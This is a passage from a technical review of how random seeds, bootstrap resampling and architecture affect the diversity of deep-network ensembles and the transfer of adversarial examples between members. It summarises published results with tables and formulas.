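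Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, draw on work of 2019 in which Fort and colleagues dealt with this problem. Fort and colleagues compared each network $f$, with accuracy $a$, to a reference network $f_0$, and divided the disagreement by the error rate of $f$:

$$\frac{\Pr\left(f(x) \ne f_0(x)\right)}{1-a}$$

The diversity–accuracy plane is a plot of this score, the disagreement rate divided by the error rate, against accuracy. A useful ensemble member is high on both. The damaged copy disagrees with the original on 10% of images and has an error rate of 30%, so it scores 0.33. Two ten-class networks that are each right 80% of the time and make entirely unrelated mistakes would disagree on 35.6% of images and score 1.78.

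Fort and colleagues found that networks trained from separate random starts combined accuracy and diversity better than networks sampled from the neighbourhood of one trained solution. Sampling takes less compute, but the sampled networks made similar predictions even though their weights were often very different. The same was true of snapshots saved at different points of one training run. Distance between weights is therefore a poor guide to diversity, but a new seed usually leads to a different function.

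*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports the same contrast for BatchEnsemble, a method that saves memory by letting members share most of their weights. In ensembles of four small networks trained on handwritten digits, separately trained members disagreed substantially on both ordinary and shifted test images, while BatchEnsemble members hardly ever did.

Networks that compute different functions can still make many of the same mistakes. *Why M Heads are Better than One* reports oracle accuracy, the share of images that at least one member gets right. For four networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, it was 89.9%, so all four were wrong on 10.1% of images. A single network was wrong on about 23%. If the failures had been independent, all four would have been wrong on only 0.3%.

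The gain from averaging over seeds can also be small. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) averaged three seeds for each of six architectures that detect pneumonia in children. Average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, changed by −0.001 to +0.014. The two weakest architectures gained the most.

### What bagging costs a deep network

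*Why M Heads are Better than One* compares ensembles built with new random seeds, with bagging from identical initial weights, and with both. It uses four members on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and five on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), where it tests two architectures, AlexNet and Network in Network (NiN). Each figure is the mean accuracy over three trials.

| Task and network | Single network | New seeds | Bagging | Both |
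|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77.1% | 80.7% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100, NiN | 60.2% | 66.5% | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.8% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet, NiN | 58.9% | 64.1% | 55.0% | 60.5% |

Ensembles built with new random seeds beat bagged ensembles in every comparison, by between 2.3 and 9.1 percentage points. The paper's text states that all the ensembles beat a single network, but its figures show that the bagged NiN ensemble on ImageNet did almost four points worse than a single network. Giving the bagged members different seeds as well eliminated that deficit but changed the other results little.

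The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to the training images that each bagged member never sees, but the duplicates in a bootstrap sample might also lower accuracy. To separate the two effects, the CIFAR-10 experiment was repeated without duplicates, using 31,500 distinct images, about as many as a bootstrap sample contains. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the missing images account for most of the drop.

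Oracle accuracy, the share of inputs that at least one member classifies correctly, was 89.9% on CIFAR-10 for both methods, but averaging lost the right answer more often with bagging. According to the paper, this is probably because bagged members are too confident when they are wrong. Overconfidence explains less of the loss on the other datasets, because bagging also lowered oracle accuracy by 3.2 points on CIFAR-100 and by 5.8 points for NiN on ImageNet, which means that all the members were wrong on the same input more often.

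Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, reached the same conclusion while trying to build an ensemble whose probabilities reflect how uncertain it should be. Bagging worsened performance in their experiments, while random initial weights and shuffled data were enough for good results. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, also found no improvement from adding bagging to different seeds.

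Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) found in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* that bootstrap ensembles of deep networks had no advantage over simpler baselines, even after adjusting for the share of distinct examples. This fits with the earlier control experiment. Bagging loses accuracy because of the missing images, but replacing them doesn't give it an advantage, because different seeds already supply much of the diversity that resampling would add.

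### How much resampling adds

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the two contributions separately. Their measure uses entropy, $H$, which is high when a classifier spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it is certain. They take the entropy of the average prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$H\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i\right) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

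If two members put 90% on opposite classes, the measure is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$. If both give each class 50%, it is zero because their predictions are identical. The measure therefore separates disagreement between members from uncertainty they share.

Jain and Bates made ten randomised versions of the CIFAR-10 training set and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. Averaging over the seeds within each version isolates the effect of the data, and the spread within a version is the effect of the seed. They repeated the procedure on three other datasets, with four versions and four seeds for ImageNet.

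| Dataset | Training examples | Effect of resampling relative to effect of seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.50 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.42 |

Seeds contributed more than resampling on every dataset. The ratios for resampling may even be too high, because averaging over only four or ten seeds leaves some seed noise, which then counts as an effect of the data. This matters most for ImageNet. But the two effects add up, so varying both seed and data should make an ensemble more diverse than varying the seed alone.

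Jain and Bates gave every training example a random weight instead of drawing ordinary bootstrap samples, so some examples counted for more than others but none was left out. This avoids much of the accuracy loss from bagging, and it probably changes the networks less than leaving out a third of the examples would. Their result is good evidence that seeds matter more than moderate changes in the data, but it doesn't measure the full diversity of bagged members.

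Resampling may matter more when data are scarce or noisy. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) trained 50 networks on the same numerical targets and 50 on targets with fresh random noise. With fewer than 5,000 data points, noise in the targets caused more of the variation between networks than randomness in training did. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) gave random labels to 1% of CIFAR-10 images and found that bootstrapping helped larger ensembles, but only on joint predictions, which assign a probability to the labels of several images together.

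The choice of measure can also change how training methods rank. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) compares four ways of training an ensemble and adopts bootstrap resampling for its uncertainty estimates. But when diversity was measured by the similarity of members' internal representations, bootstrap members gained less diversity (0.035) than members trained in two of the other ways (0.042 and 0.041).

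### Where architecture falls

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues put seeds and architectures on one scale. They took ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and paired it with models that differed from it by progressively more:

- the same network with a new random start
- the same architecture with different training settings, such as the learning rate
- a different architecture
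- a different training objective
- a different and usually much larger training dataset

Researchers measured error inconsistency for each pair of models, which is the share of test images that exactly one of the two gets right. Less accurate models differ more by this measure simply because they make more errors, so the main comparison included only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%.

A further correction is possible. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for image classifiers trained on web data, uses a measure called error consistency. Let $c$ be the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their accuracies. Then

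$$\kappa = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}, \qquad c_0 = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

where $c_0$ is the agreement expected by chance. Independent errors give $\kappa = 0$ and identical errors give $\kappa = 1$. The table applies this formula to some of the pairs that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested.

| Model paired with ResNet-50 | Main difference | Its accuracy | Only one right | $\kappa$ | Accuracy of the pair |
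|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | seed | 76.2% | 8.5% | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50, 0.7 dropout | training setting | 74.5% | 10.6% | 0.71 | 76.9% |
| MobileNet-V2 | architecture | 77.3% | 10.3% | 0.71 | 78.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | architecture | 76.9% | 11.4% | 0.68 | 78.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | architecture | 74.6% | 14.7% | 0.60 | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | objective | 75.6% | 12.8% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| ALIGN | objective and dataset | 75.5% | 23.0% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

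Changing the architecture makes members differ more than changing the seed or training settings, but less than changing the training objective or dataset. All 17 alternative architectures had a higher error inconsistency with ResNet-50 than the reseeded copy did, averaging 11.7% compared with the copy's 8.5%. The smallest increase over the reseeded copy was slight and came from MobileNet-V2, which is convolutional like ResNet-50. The largest was substantial and came from ViT-B/16, a transformer.

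The categories overlap, though. Some changes in training settings produced more inconsistency than some changes in architecture, and ViT-B/16 differed from ResNet-50 more than either of the models trained with a new objective did. More inconsistency does not always improve an ensemble. The network with heavy dropout was wrong on different images more often than the reseeded copy, but it was less accurate and made a worse ensemble.

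Even the models that differed more from the original network shared most of its errors. The accuracies and inconsistency rates imply that the reseeded copy was wrong on about 83% of the images that the original network got wrong, ViT-B/16 on about 73%, and ALIGN, which was trained on a huge set of captioned web images, on about 53%. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 25%.

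Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also combined the final features of two models, kept the features whose variation differed most from the rest, and trained a linear classifier on them. The classifier needed an average of 2,304 features to reach 76% accuracy when the models had different seeds, 1,392 when they had different architectures and 512 when they had different training datasets. The combined features were less repetitive when the models differed in architecture or dataset, which is some evidence that those models had learned different things.

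The comparison does not isolate architecture. Models with different architectures also had different random starts and often different training settings, since settings that suit one network may suit another badly. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. Their main list also includes only one pair of models that differ only in seed, so it does not show how much such pairs vary.

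The dataset result does not support bagging, because ALIGN's training data came from a different source and had captions instead of class labels, whereas two bootstrap samples are drawn from a single collection and overlap heavily. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did not test bagged pairs. The experiments on bagging and on architecture suggest that architecture adds more useful diversity than resampling does, but they do not prove it, because they used different networks and measures.

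Recent work supports the view that models with different architectures differ in many ways but still share a set of errors. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten models that classify land cover from hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel. The best and worst models differed by 0.173 on an accuracy score that weights all classes equally, eleven times the average variation between seeds. But of the pixels that at least one model misclassified, 30% were misclassified by seven or more. In one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all from two classes.

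The four strongest models came from different families, and their errors overlapped more than average (0.537 against 0.471, where 1 would mean identical errors). So part of the apparent diversity between architectures may come from weaker models making extra mistakes of their own. These figures compare only different architectures, so they don't measure whether errors would overlap even more between two seeds of the same architecture.

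*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 images of skin lesions that every model it tested misclassified. If each image had been equally likely to cause an error, we would expect between zero and three such images. The study suggests several possible causes, including ambiguous images and shared training data or architectures. No choice of seed, sample or architecture would help much with ambiguous images.

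### From ordinary mistakes to attacks

Attack experiments usually start from images that the models classify correctly, which make up about 72% of the test set for the two ResNet-50 networks with different seeds. Error inconsistency carries no information about how those images could be attacked, so it does not establish that a designer who wants protection from attack should choose different architectures first, new seeds second and bagging last.

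Two members can make unrelated mistakes on ordinary images and still fail on the same altered images. Suppose each member's score is the sum of a part that both members share and a part of its own, and the member gives the right class if the score is positive. On ordinary images the shared part is always 1, and each member's own part is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6. Each member is then wrong on 4.8% of ordinary images, and both are wrong on 0.2%, the rate expected if their mistakes are independent.

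If an attacker lowers the shared part by 3, the average score falls from 1 to −2, and both members are wrong on 99.9% of the altered images. The ordinary test set did not reveal this weakness because the shared part never caused a mistake there.

Natural variation could easily fail to expose such a weakness. Suppose the shared part is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a small colour image, with weights of equal size. An attacker moves every value in the harmful direction, so the effects add up. If each value moved by the same amount in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel. The typical change in the sum would be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, so the shared part would move by about 0.05 instead of 3. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend training on FGSM examples for a related reason, because the gradient shows which direction will raise the loss,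 whereas a random direction may not raise it at all.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues concluded that differently trained models learn overlapping sets of features, along with some that only one model learns. The unshared features help the ensemble on ordinary images, but an attacker can target the shared ones. Attacks often transfer between networks that differ only in seed. The feature experiment gives some reason to expect less overlap between different architectures, but it involved no attack, so it does not show whether the remaining overlap is easy to exploit.

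Classifiers can also make similar errors on ordinary inputs and still be vulnerable to different perturbations. If a photograph of a skin lesion is ambiguous, all good classifiers may get it wrong, even if an attacker would need a different perturbation to fool each of them on a clear photograph. Removing the ambiguous images from the test set would make the models' errors look much less alike without changing the models.

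Ordinary errors set a minimum for shared vulnerability. The definition of a jointly vulnerable input allows any perturbation up to the budget, including none, so an image that most members already get wrong is jointly vulnerable at every budget. In any attack experiment that counts the whole test set, the jointly vulnerable share is therefore at least the share of these images. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, all four members were wrong on 10.1% of CIFAR-10 images with either new seeds or bagging, so neither method starts with an advantage by this count. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 21.4% for new seeds and 24.5% for bagging.

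A bagged ensemble is therefore sometimes a few percentage points less accurate on ordinary inputs. It can still be more accurate under attack if its members share fewer weaknesses on the images they classify correctly, and Strauss and colleagues found that bagging did perform better under attack.

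## How often an attack on one member fools another

Transfer experiments test directly for shared weaknesses. The experimenter makes adversarial examples against one model, the source, and counts how many a second model, the target, also misclassifies.

### What a transfer rate counts

Suppose two models both classify 900 test images correctly. An attack fools the source on 450 of them, and 400 of those also fool the target. The transfer rate is 89% measured over the attacks that worked on the source, but 44% measured over all the images attacked. The two rates are close only if the attack nearly always works on the source.

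*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts in the first way and leaves out images that either model already got wrong. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) counts every altered image that the target misclassifies, including those it would have misclassified unaltered. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports how far the target's accuracy falls. Because these measures differ, comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

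### Networks that differ only in seed

*TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) reports the most thorough measurement for seeds. They trained ten copies of each network on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, attacked every copy with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 8 on the 255 scale, and tested the resulting images on the other nine, which gives 90 ordered pairs per network. ResNet18 is an 18-layer convolutional network with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, and VGG11 is an 11-layer network without them. SGD and Adam are two rules for turning gradients into weight updates.

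| Network | Training rule | Average transfer between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | SGD | 89.9% |
| ResNet18 | Adam | 98.2% |
| VGG11 | SGD | 58.6% |
| VGG11 | Adam | 51.8% |

Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that initialisation plays no significant role in transfer, because the transfer rate hardly varied between pairs of models. For ResNet18 trained with SGD, an average of 8,166 images transferred, with a standard deviation of 104, or about one percentage point.

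The small spread shows only that no seed is special, and new seeds can still help an ensemble. The transfer rate itself measures how much vulnerability two networks with different seeds share. If a new seed changed nothing, the two networks would be identical and every successful attack would transfer, so the benefit of reseeding is the gap between the transfer rate and 100%. That gap is about 10 points for ResNet18 trained with SGD and less than 2 with Adam. For VGG11, it is 41 points with SGD and 48 with Adam.

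Even the larger gaps don't protect a majority vote very well. If an attack on one of eleven members transferred to each of the others independently at a rate of 58.6%, it would still defeat the majority about 81% of the time.

The transfer rate also seems to depend on details unrelated to the seed. An earlier version of the same paper used four seeds, a single source network and 1,000 images that all the models classified correctly. Transfer rates were 51% to 57% for ResNet18 and 71% to 76% for VGG11, the reverse of their order in the later version. On CIFAR-100, VGG11 had rates of 64% to 68% without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, and 44% to 47% with it. Quoting any one of these figures as the general transfer rate between seeds would be unwise.

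### How far the attack goes past the boundary

The choice of attack can greatly change how often an attack on one member fools another. An attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 searches for a change to the input that is small in Euclidean distance and gives a wrong class a higher score than the right one. A setting called confidence sets the minimum margin between the two scores. At confidence 0, the search can stop as soon as the wrong class is ahead.

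Between ResNet18 networks trained with SGD from different seeds, 3.9% of these examples transferred at confidence 0 and 82.9% at confidence 30. Testing only at confidence 0 would therefore overstate how much protection new seeds give.

Measurements by Tramèr and colleagues help to explain the jump. They moved handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset in the direction of an adversarial example and recorded how far each digit had to go before each of two networks classified it differently. The source network's classification changed after an average Euclidean distance of 1.64, and the average gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. An attack that stops at the first boundary fails on the second network whenever that network's boundary is further out, but one that moves the digit by 5, as theirs did, usually goes well past both.

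So a low transfer rate at confidence 0 is weak evidence that two networks have different weaknesses, because the attacker may have stopped too soon. Ravikumar and colleagues left DeepFool, which also looks for the smallest change that fools a network, out of the rest of their transfer analysis.

The budget can also change which pair looks safer. Ravikumar and colleagues measured PGD transfer at 20 budgets and found that the curves for different pairs cross. They describe the number of images that transfer from a source $s$ to a target $t$ by

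$$f_{st}(\epsilon) = a\left(1 - e^{-b\epsilon}\right)$$

where $a$ is the level that transfer approaches at large budgets and $b$ sets how fast it gets there. To see how curves of this kind cross, take one pair with $a = 60\%$ and $b = 0.5$ per grey level, and another with $a = 95\%$ and $b = 0.15$. At a budget of 2 the first pair has more transfer, 38% against 25%. At a budget of 8 it has less, 59% against 66%. (These numbers are invented.) An experiment at one budget therefore can't settle which pair of members a designer should prefer.

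### Members with no training data in common

In an early test of transfer, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*) split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits and trained networks from scratch on each. A "relatively large fraction" of the adversarial examples made against a network trained on one half also fooled a network trained on the other. They had expected the smallest successful perturbation to be a random artifact of one training run, and they considered transfer between separate training sets the most surprising result.

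Papernot and colleagues trained a model with each of five learning techniques on each of five disjoint sets of 10,000 handwritten digits. They attacked each model and tested the altered digits on the other four models trained with the same technique. For the differentiable models they used FGSM with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 on the 255 scale. This is nearly ten times the budget in the experiments with seeds, though handwritten digits stay readable under larger changes than photographs do.

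More than 94% of the adversarial examples transferred in every pairing of logistic regressions, even though the models were trained on samples with no digit in common. This is the experiment's cleanest test of data diversity because the loss is convex, so the training data are essentially the only reason for two models to differ.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, illustrates why an attack on one model can fool another with two logistic regressions trained to separate 3s from 7s on different subsets of MNIST. Their weights look alike, so FGSM computes nearly the same perturbation for both.

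In every pairing of neural networks, at least 49% of attacks transferred. We can't attribute the failures to differences in training data, because networks trained on different sets also started from different random weights, and the experiment had no pairs trained on the same set. Ravikumar and colleagues found transfer rates of 50% to 60% between VGG11 networks trained on identical data with different seeds. The tasks and budgets differ too much for a close comparison, but different seeds alone could explain a rate of around 49%.

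Attacks also transferred less often between support vector machines trained on different data, which place a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and the same was true of decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Papernot and colleagues suggest that trees and nearest-neighbour models shared fewer weaknesses because they have no gradient. For trees, another possible explanation is that the attack made smaller changes, which transfer badly. In a related experiment, the attack on trees changed the digits by only about a tenth as much in total as the attacks on the other models.

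### From disjoint sets to bootstrap samples

Unlike these disjoint sets, bootstrap samples from the same training set overlap, and 63.2% of the distinct images in one sample also appear in another. If networks with no training images in common share vulnerabilities, networks with 63% in common should share at least as many. This assumes that transfer rises steadily with overlap, which Richards and colleagues tested.

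They gave the source and target models the same design and trained each on half of the available data, so they could vary the overlap between the training sets from 0% to 100% without changing the size of either. They also varied how many classes the two models shared. They attacked with PGD, using a budget of 0.3 and up to 1,000 steps, and averaged the results over five runs on most datasets.

| Dataset | Correlation between shared data and attack success |
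|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes) | 0.82 |

Attacks usually transferred better between models that shared more training data, but not always. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked better on a network trained on none of the source model's images than on one trained on all of them. On Mini-ImageNet, the attack succeeded 35% of the time between models that shared 75% of their data and half of their classes, a higher rate than for any neighbouring combination of data and class overlap. Richards and colleagues offer no theory for these exceptions.

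The irregularity probably arises partly because the correlations in the table pool models that share all of their classes with models that share very few. Members of an ensemble always have the same classes. Richards and colleagues also built an attack that hides a random selection of classes at each step, so that it can't depend on any one of them. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, this attack's success rose smoothly with the amount of shared data.

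For bagging, the relevant comparison is between full overlap and about 63% overlap in training images. With full overlap, the two networks differ only in their random choices during training. The results on the larger datasets suggest that reducing the overlap to about 63% lowers transfer somewhat. But the training sets contained no duplicates, and every model had the same number of distinct images, so the experiment doesn't show how bagging's reduction in distinct images would affect transfer.

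Changing where the training data come from affects transfer more than resampling the same dataset. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, studied classifiers that recognise a wearer's activity from motion sensors. They tested transfer between people, positions on the body and datasets, and found that transfer fell sharply as the data for the source and target classifiers became more distinct.

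Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, argue that the usual practice of testing transfer between models trained on the same benchmark has probably made attackers look too strong, since a real attacker may not have the target's data. This is a fair objection to many studies of outside attackers, but it applies less to transfer between ensemble members, which are normally trained on data from one dataset. Inkawhich and colleagues also made models give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing, even when those models shared no training images or classes with the attacker's own, so even training on a different dataset does not guarantee that an attack will fail to transfer.

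### Different designs

Ravikumar and colleagues compared nine convolutional designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including shallow and deep ResNets, VGG networks with and without batch normalisation, DenseNet121 and a wide ResNet. They averaged over five seeds for each. In the first version of the paper, they reported that a mismatch between architectures significantly reduced transfer, while initialising with a new seed did not.

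The reduction in transfer depends on which architectures a developer combines. Attacks made on one VGG network transferred well to others, so an ensemble of VGG11 and VGG19 gains little from combining two architectures. Attacks from almost every source model easily fooled ResNets, and attacks made on VGG networks fooled ResNets more often than the reverse. Transfer was also considerably lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

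This asymmetry matters for an ensemble because an attacker who knows the members can choose which one to attack. Ravikumar and colleagues score each pair by the average of its two directions, which can hide a high transfer rate in one direction. If 90% of attacks transfer from $A$ to $B$ and 30% from $B$ to $A$, the pair scores 60%, but the attacker will start from $A$ and get the 90% rate.

Differences in perturbation size may explain some of the asymmetry. Szegedy and colleagues tested linear classifiers with weaker and stronger penalties on their weights, using an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model. In one pair, examples made on the more heavily penalised model fooled the other 87.1% of the time, while only 11.7% transferred in the opposite direction. But the perturbations made on the more heavily penalised model were about 60% larger. PGD with a fixed budget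 mostly removes this difference, so the asymmetry between VGG networks and ResNets probably has another cause. Ravikumar and colleagues point to skip connections, which other researchers have used to build attacks that transfer better.

Szegedy and colleagues' two networks with hidden layers differed much less. One had two layers of 100 units and the other had two layers of 200. The transfer rate was 6.6% from the narrower network to the wider and 20.3% the other way. These rates are low for the same reason as the Carlini–Wagner rate at confidence 0, but they are still higher than the 4% to 5% error rates that random noise about five times as large caused in the same networks.

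Ravikumar and colleagues obtained larger reductions in transfer by rounding every input value to a few levels before it reached the first layer. Transfer was very low for networks with one- or two-bit inputs, especially when they were the targets. Rounding removes most small changes to the input. As a rough estimate for one-bit inputs, which have a single threshold, a change of 8 pushes only about 3% of pixels across it if their values are spread evenly from 0 to 255. An attack made on a network that receives the full range of values is not aimed at those few pixels.

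Rounding the inputs lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 classified 93.3% of them correctly with full-precision inputs, 88.2% with two-bit inputs and 78.3% with one-bit inputs. The 15-point drop at one bit is much larger than the loss bagging usually causes. Rounding also destroys the gradient, so Ravikumar and colleagues had to substitute a smooth approximation when they attacked a network with rounded inputs.

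Changing the optimizer, which takes a developer one line of code, can also affect transfer. Adversarial examples made on networks trained with SGD transferred well to networks trained with Adam, but not the other way around. Like the results with different seeds, this casts some doubt on any experiment that changed architectures and training settings together, since the settings may explain part of the effect.

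### Entirely different kinds of model

Papernot and colleagues also trained a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on all 50,000 MNIST training digits. Attacks on the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.4% of the time and the decision tree 87.4% of the time. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with rates from 0.8% to 38.3% depending on which model the attack was made against. The decision tree was the easiest, with rates from 47.2% to 89.3%.

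When the five models voted, attacks on the logistic regression defeated the vote 44.1% of the time. This is lower than the pairwise rates would suggest, though it still seems high for such a varied ensemble. The rates for the support vector machine and the tree add up to 179%, so at least 79% of these examples must have fooled both. Counting the logistic regression itself, three of the five members were wrong in most cases.

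The vote can still be correct with three wrong members only if they predict different wrong digits. This must have happened often, unless many of the attacks failed on the logistic regression they were made on. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, supports this for photographs, describing large-scale ImageNet experiments in which attacks aimed at any wrong class transferred easily between deep networks, while attacks aimed at one chosen class transferred poorly across techniques. Different designs may therefore protect a vote even when they don't protect the individual members. This protection disappears when there are only two classes, as in spam or malware detection, because all wrong members give the same answer.

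The deep networks that Ravikumar and colleagues compared are all convolutional, so their matrices leave out the pairing that differed most on ordinary images, a convolutional network and a transformer. Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk tested this pairing in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) and found that attacks did not readily transfer in either direction. This is the strongest support for architecture diversity among the pairwise results for deep networks, but the Carlini–Wagner results suggest that a different attack on the same models could transfer much more readily.

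### Why attacks carry over

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early explanation of why networks with different starting weights, or even different training images, fail on the same altered picture. They argued that networks behave much like linear models, and that models trained for the same task resemble the same linear classifier. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack that tests a version of this idea without using any model. They took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, then shifted every digit towards the other class along the difference between the two averages, by a Euclidean distance of 4.

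| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

One perturbation, computed from the data alone, reduced the accuracy of all four classifiers. The first three had error rates of 61%, 49% and 57%. These add up to 167%, so if the three voted, at least two of them would be wrong on at least a third of the digits, however their errors overlapped. Using different designs doesn't rule out shared errors, although the convolutional network was clearly less affected than the others.

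Changing the seed doesn't change this perturbation, because the average images don't depend on the seed. Bootstrap resampling barely changes it, because with about 6,000 examples of each digit, it shifts a pixel's average value by only roughly $1/\sqrt{6000}$, or 1.3%, of that pixel's standard deviation.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed a more general account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and call a number $g(x)$ computed from the image a useful feature if it tends to agree with the label:

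$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \, g(x)\right] > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker within the budget can reverse that agreement:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \, g(x+\delta)\right] < 0$$

A faint texture that correlates with the label "cat" could be such a feature. Training rewards anything that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it, so networks learn to rely on the texture. An attack that reverses the texture then transfers to every other network that relies on it.

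The main evidence from Ilyas and colleagues is an experiment in which they altered each training image so that a network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that a person would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". New networks trained only on these pictures still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. The architectures that learned most from one network's perturbations were also the ones that attacks on that network fooled most often.

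On this account, the useful non-robust features belong to the data distribution. Attacks should therefore transfer well between models trained from different seeds, since every run has the same features to learn from. Training on bootstrap samples should reduce transfer little more than changing the seed, because a feature that helps classify thousands of images will be present in any large sample. Bagging could make a difference only when features are rare or the dataset is small. Architectures may differ in which features they learn easily, so using different ones should reduce transfer by an amount that varies from pair to pair. Data from another source may have different features altogether.

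Most of the measurements fit these predictions, including the high transfer between disjoint halves of MNIST and the drop in transfer as sensor data become more distinct. The account also allows attacks to transfer better from network $A$ to network $B$ than from $B$ to $A$. This can happen if $A$ uses only some of the features that $B$ uses, because attacks on $B$ may then act mainly on features that $A$ ignores.

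This account doesn't explain the transfer rate for any particular pair, however. ResNet18 and VGG11 learned from the same CIFAR-10 images, so the same features were available to both, yet transfer between seeds was 89.9% for ResNet18 and 58.6% for VGG11. Either separate VGG11 runs learn more varied features, or the attack made on one VGG11 network is too closely fitted to that network, and we can't tell which from this account alone.

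### Attacks that do not transfer

Two accurate models can each have adversarial examples that don't fool the other, and Tramèr and colleagues constructed such a case. They started with a linear and a quadratic model that distinguished 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then allowed negative pixel values and changed two pixels in the centre of each image so that the two had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3.

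The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute that product, so it came to rely on the new mark. A linear model can only add the pixels up, and neither pixel helps on its own because each sign occurs in both digits, so the linear model kept using the shape of the digit. An attack on the shape then fooled only the linear model, while an attack on the signs of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic one.

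This result is the best case for architecture diversity, because both models received the same images and differed only in what they could compute from them. Changing the seed would not have produced it. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any natural dataset behaves this way.

But the attacker could still fool both models with a single image by applying the two perturbations together. As with two linear classifiers at right angles, a transfer rate of about zero doesn't rule out such an input.

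How likely is such an input? One consideration is the number of directions an attacker has to choose from. Suppose that she needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the increase in loss that her full Euclidean budget could achieve along the gradient. Each perturbation that suffices must then have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient. For perturbations at right angles to each other, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so their number $k$ satisfies

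$$k\alpha^2 \le 1, \qquad k \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2}$$

Tramèr and colleagues prove that the number of mutually perpendicular directions available to an attacker is the square of her budget divided by the square of the minimum budget she needs, rounded down, unless the input has fewer dimensions than that. An attacker with twice the budget she needs has four such directions, and one with five times the budget has 25.

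They then counted the directions on MNIST with a budget of 5. For two fully connected networks of different depths, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled the source, and 25 of those also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the source's directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two different convolutional networks, 15 directions fooled the source and only about two of those also fooled the target, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

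A standard transfer test tries one perturbation direction per image and records a failure if it doesn't fool the target. An attacker who knows both members can search the other directions for one that fools both. An attacker who doesn't know them may also succeed more often than the pairwise rates suggest. Tramèr and colleagues expect that if two models each saw a different half of the input features, an attacker who trained her own model on all the features could still make examples that fool both.

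## The direct comparison of the three sources under attack

Strauss and colleagues (2017, revised 2018) built ensembles with new seeds, slightly different architectures and bootstrap samples, and ran the same attacks on all of them. Pairwise transfer tests don't measure how a whole ensemble performs, and most of them vary only one source of difference.

### Four ensembles of ten

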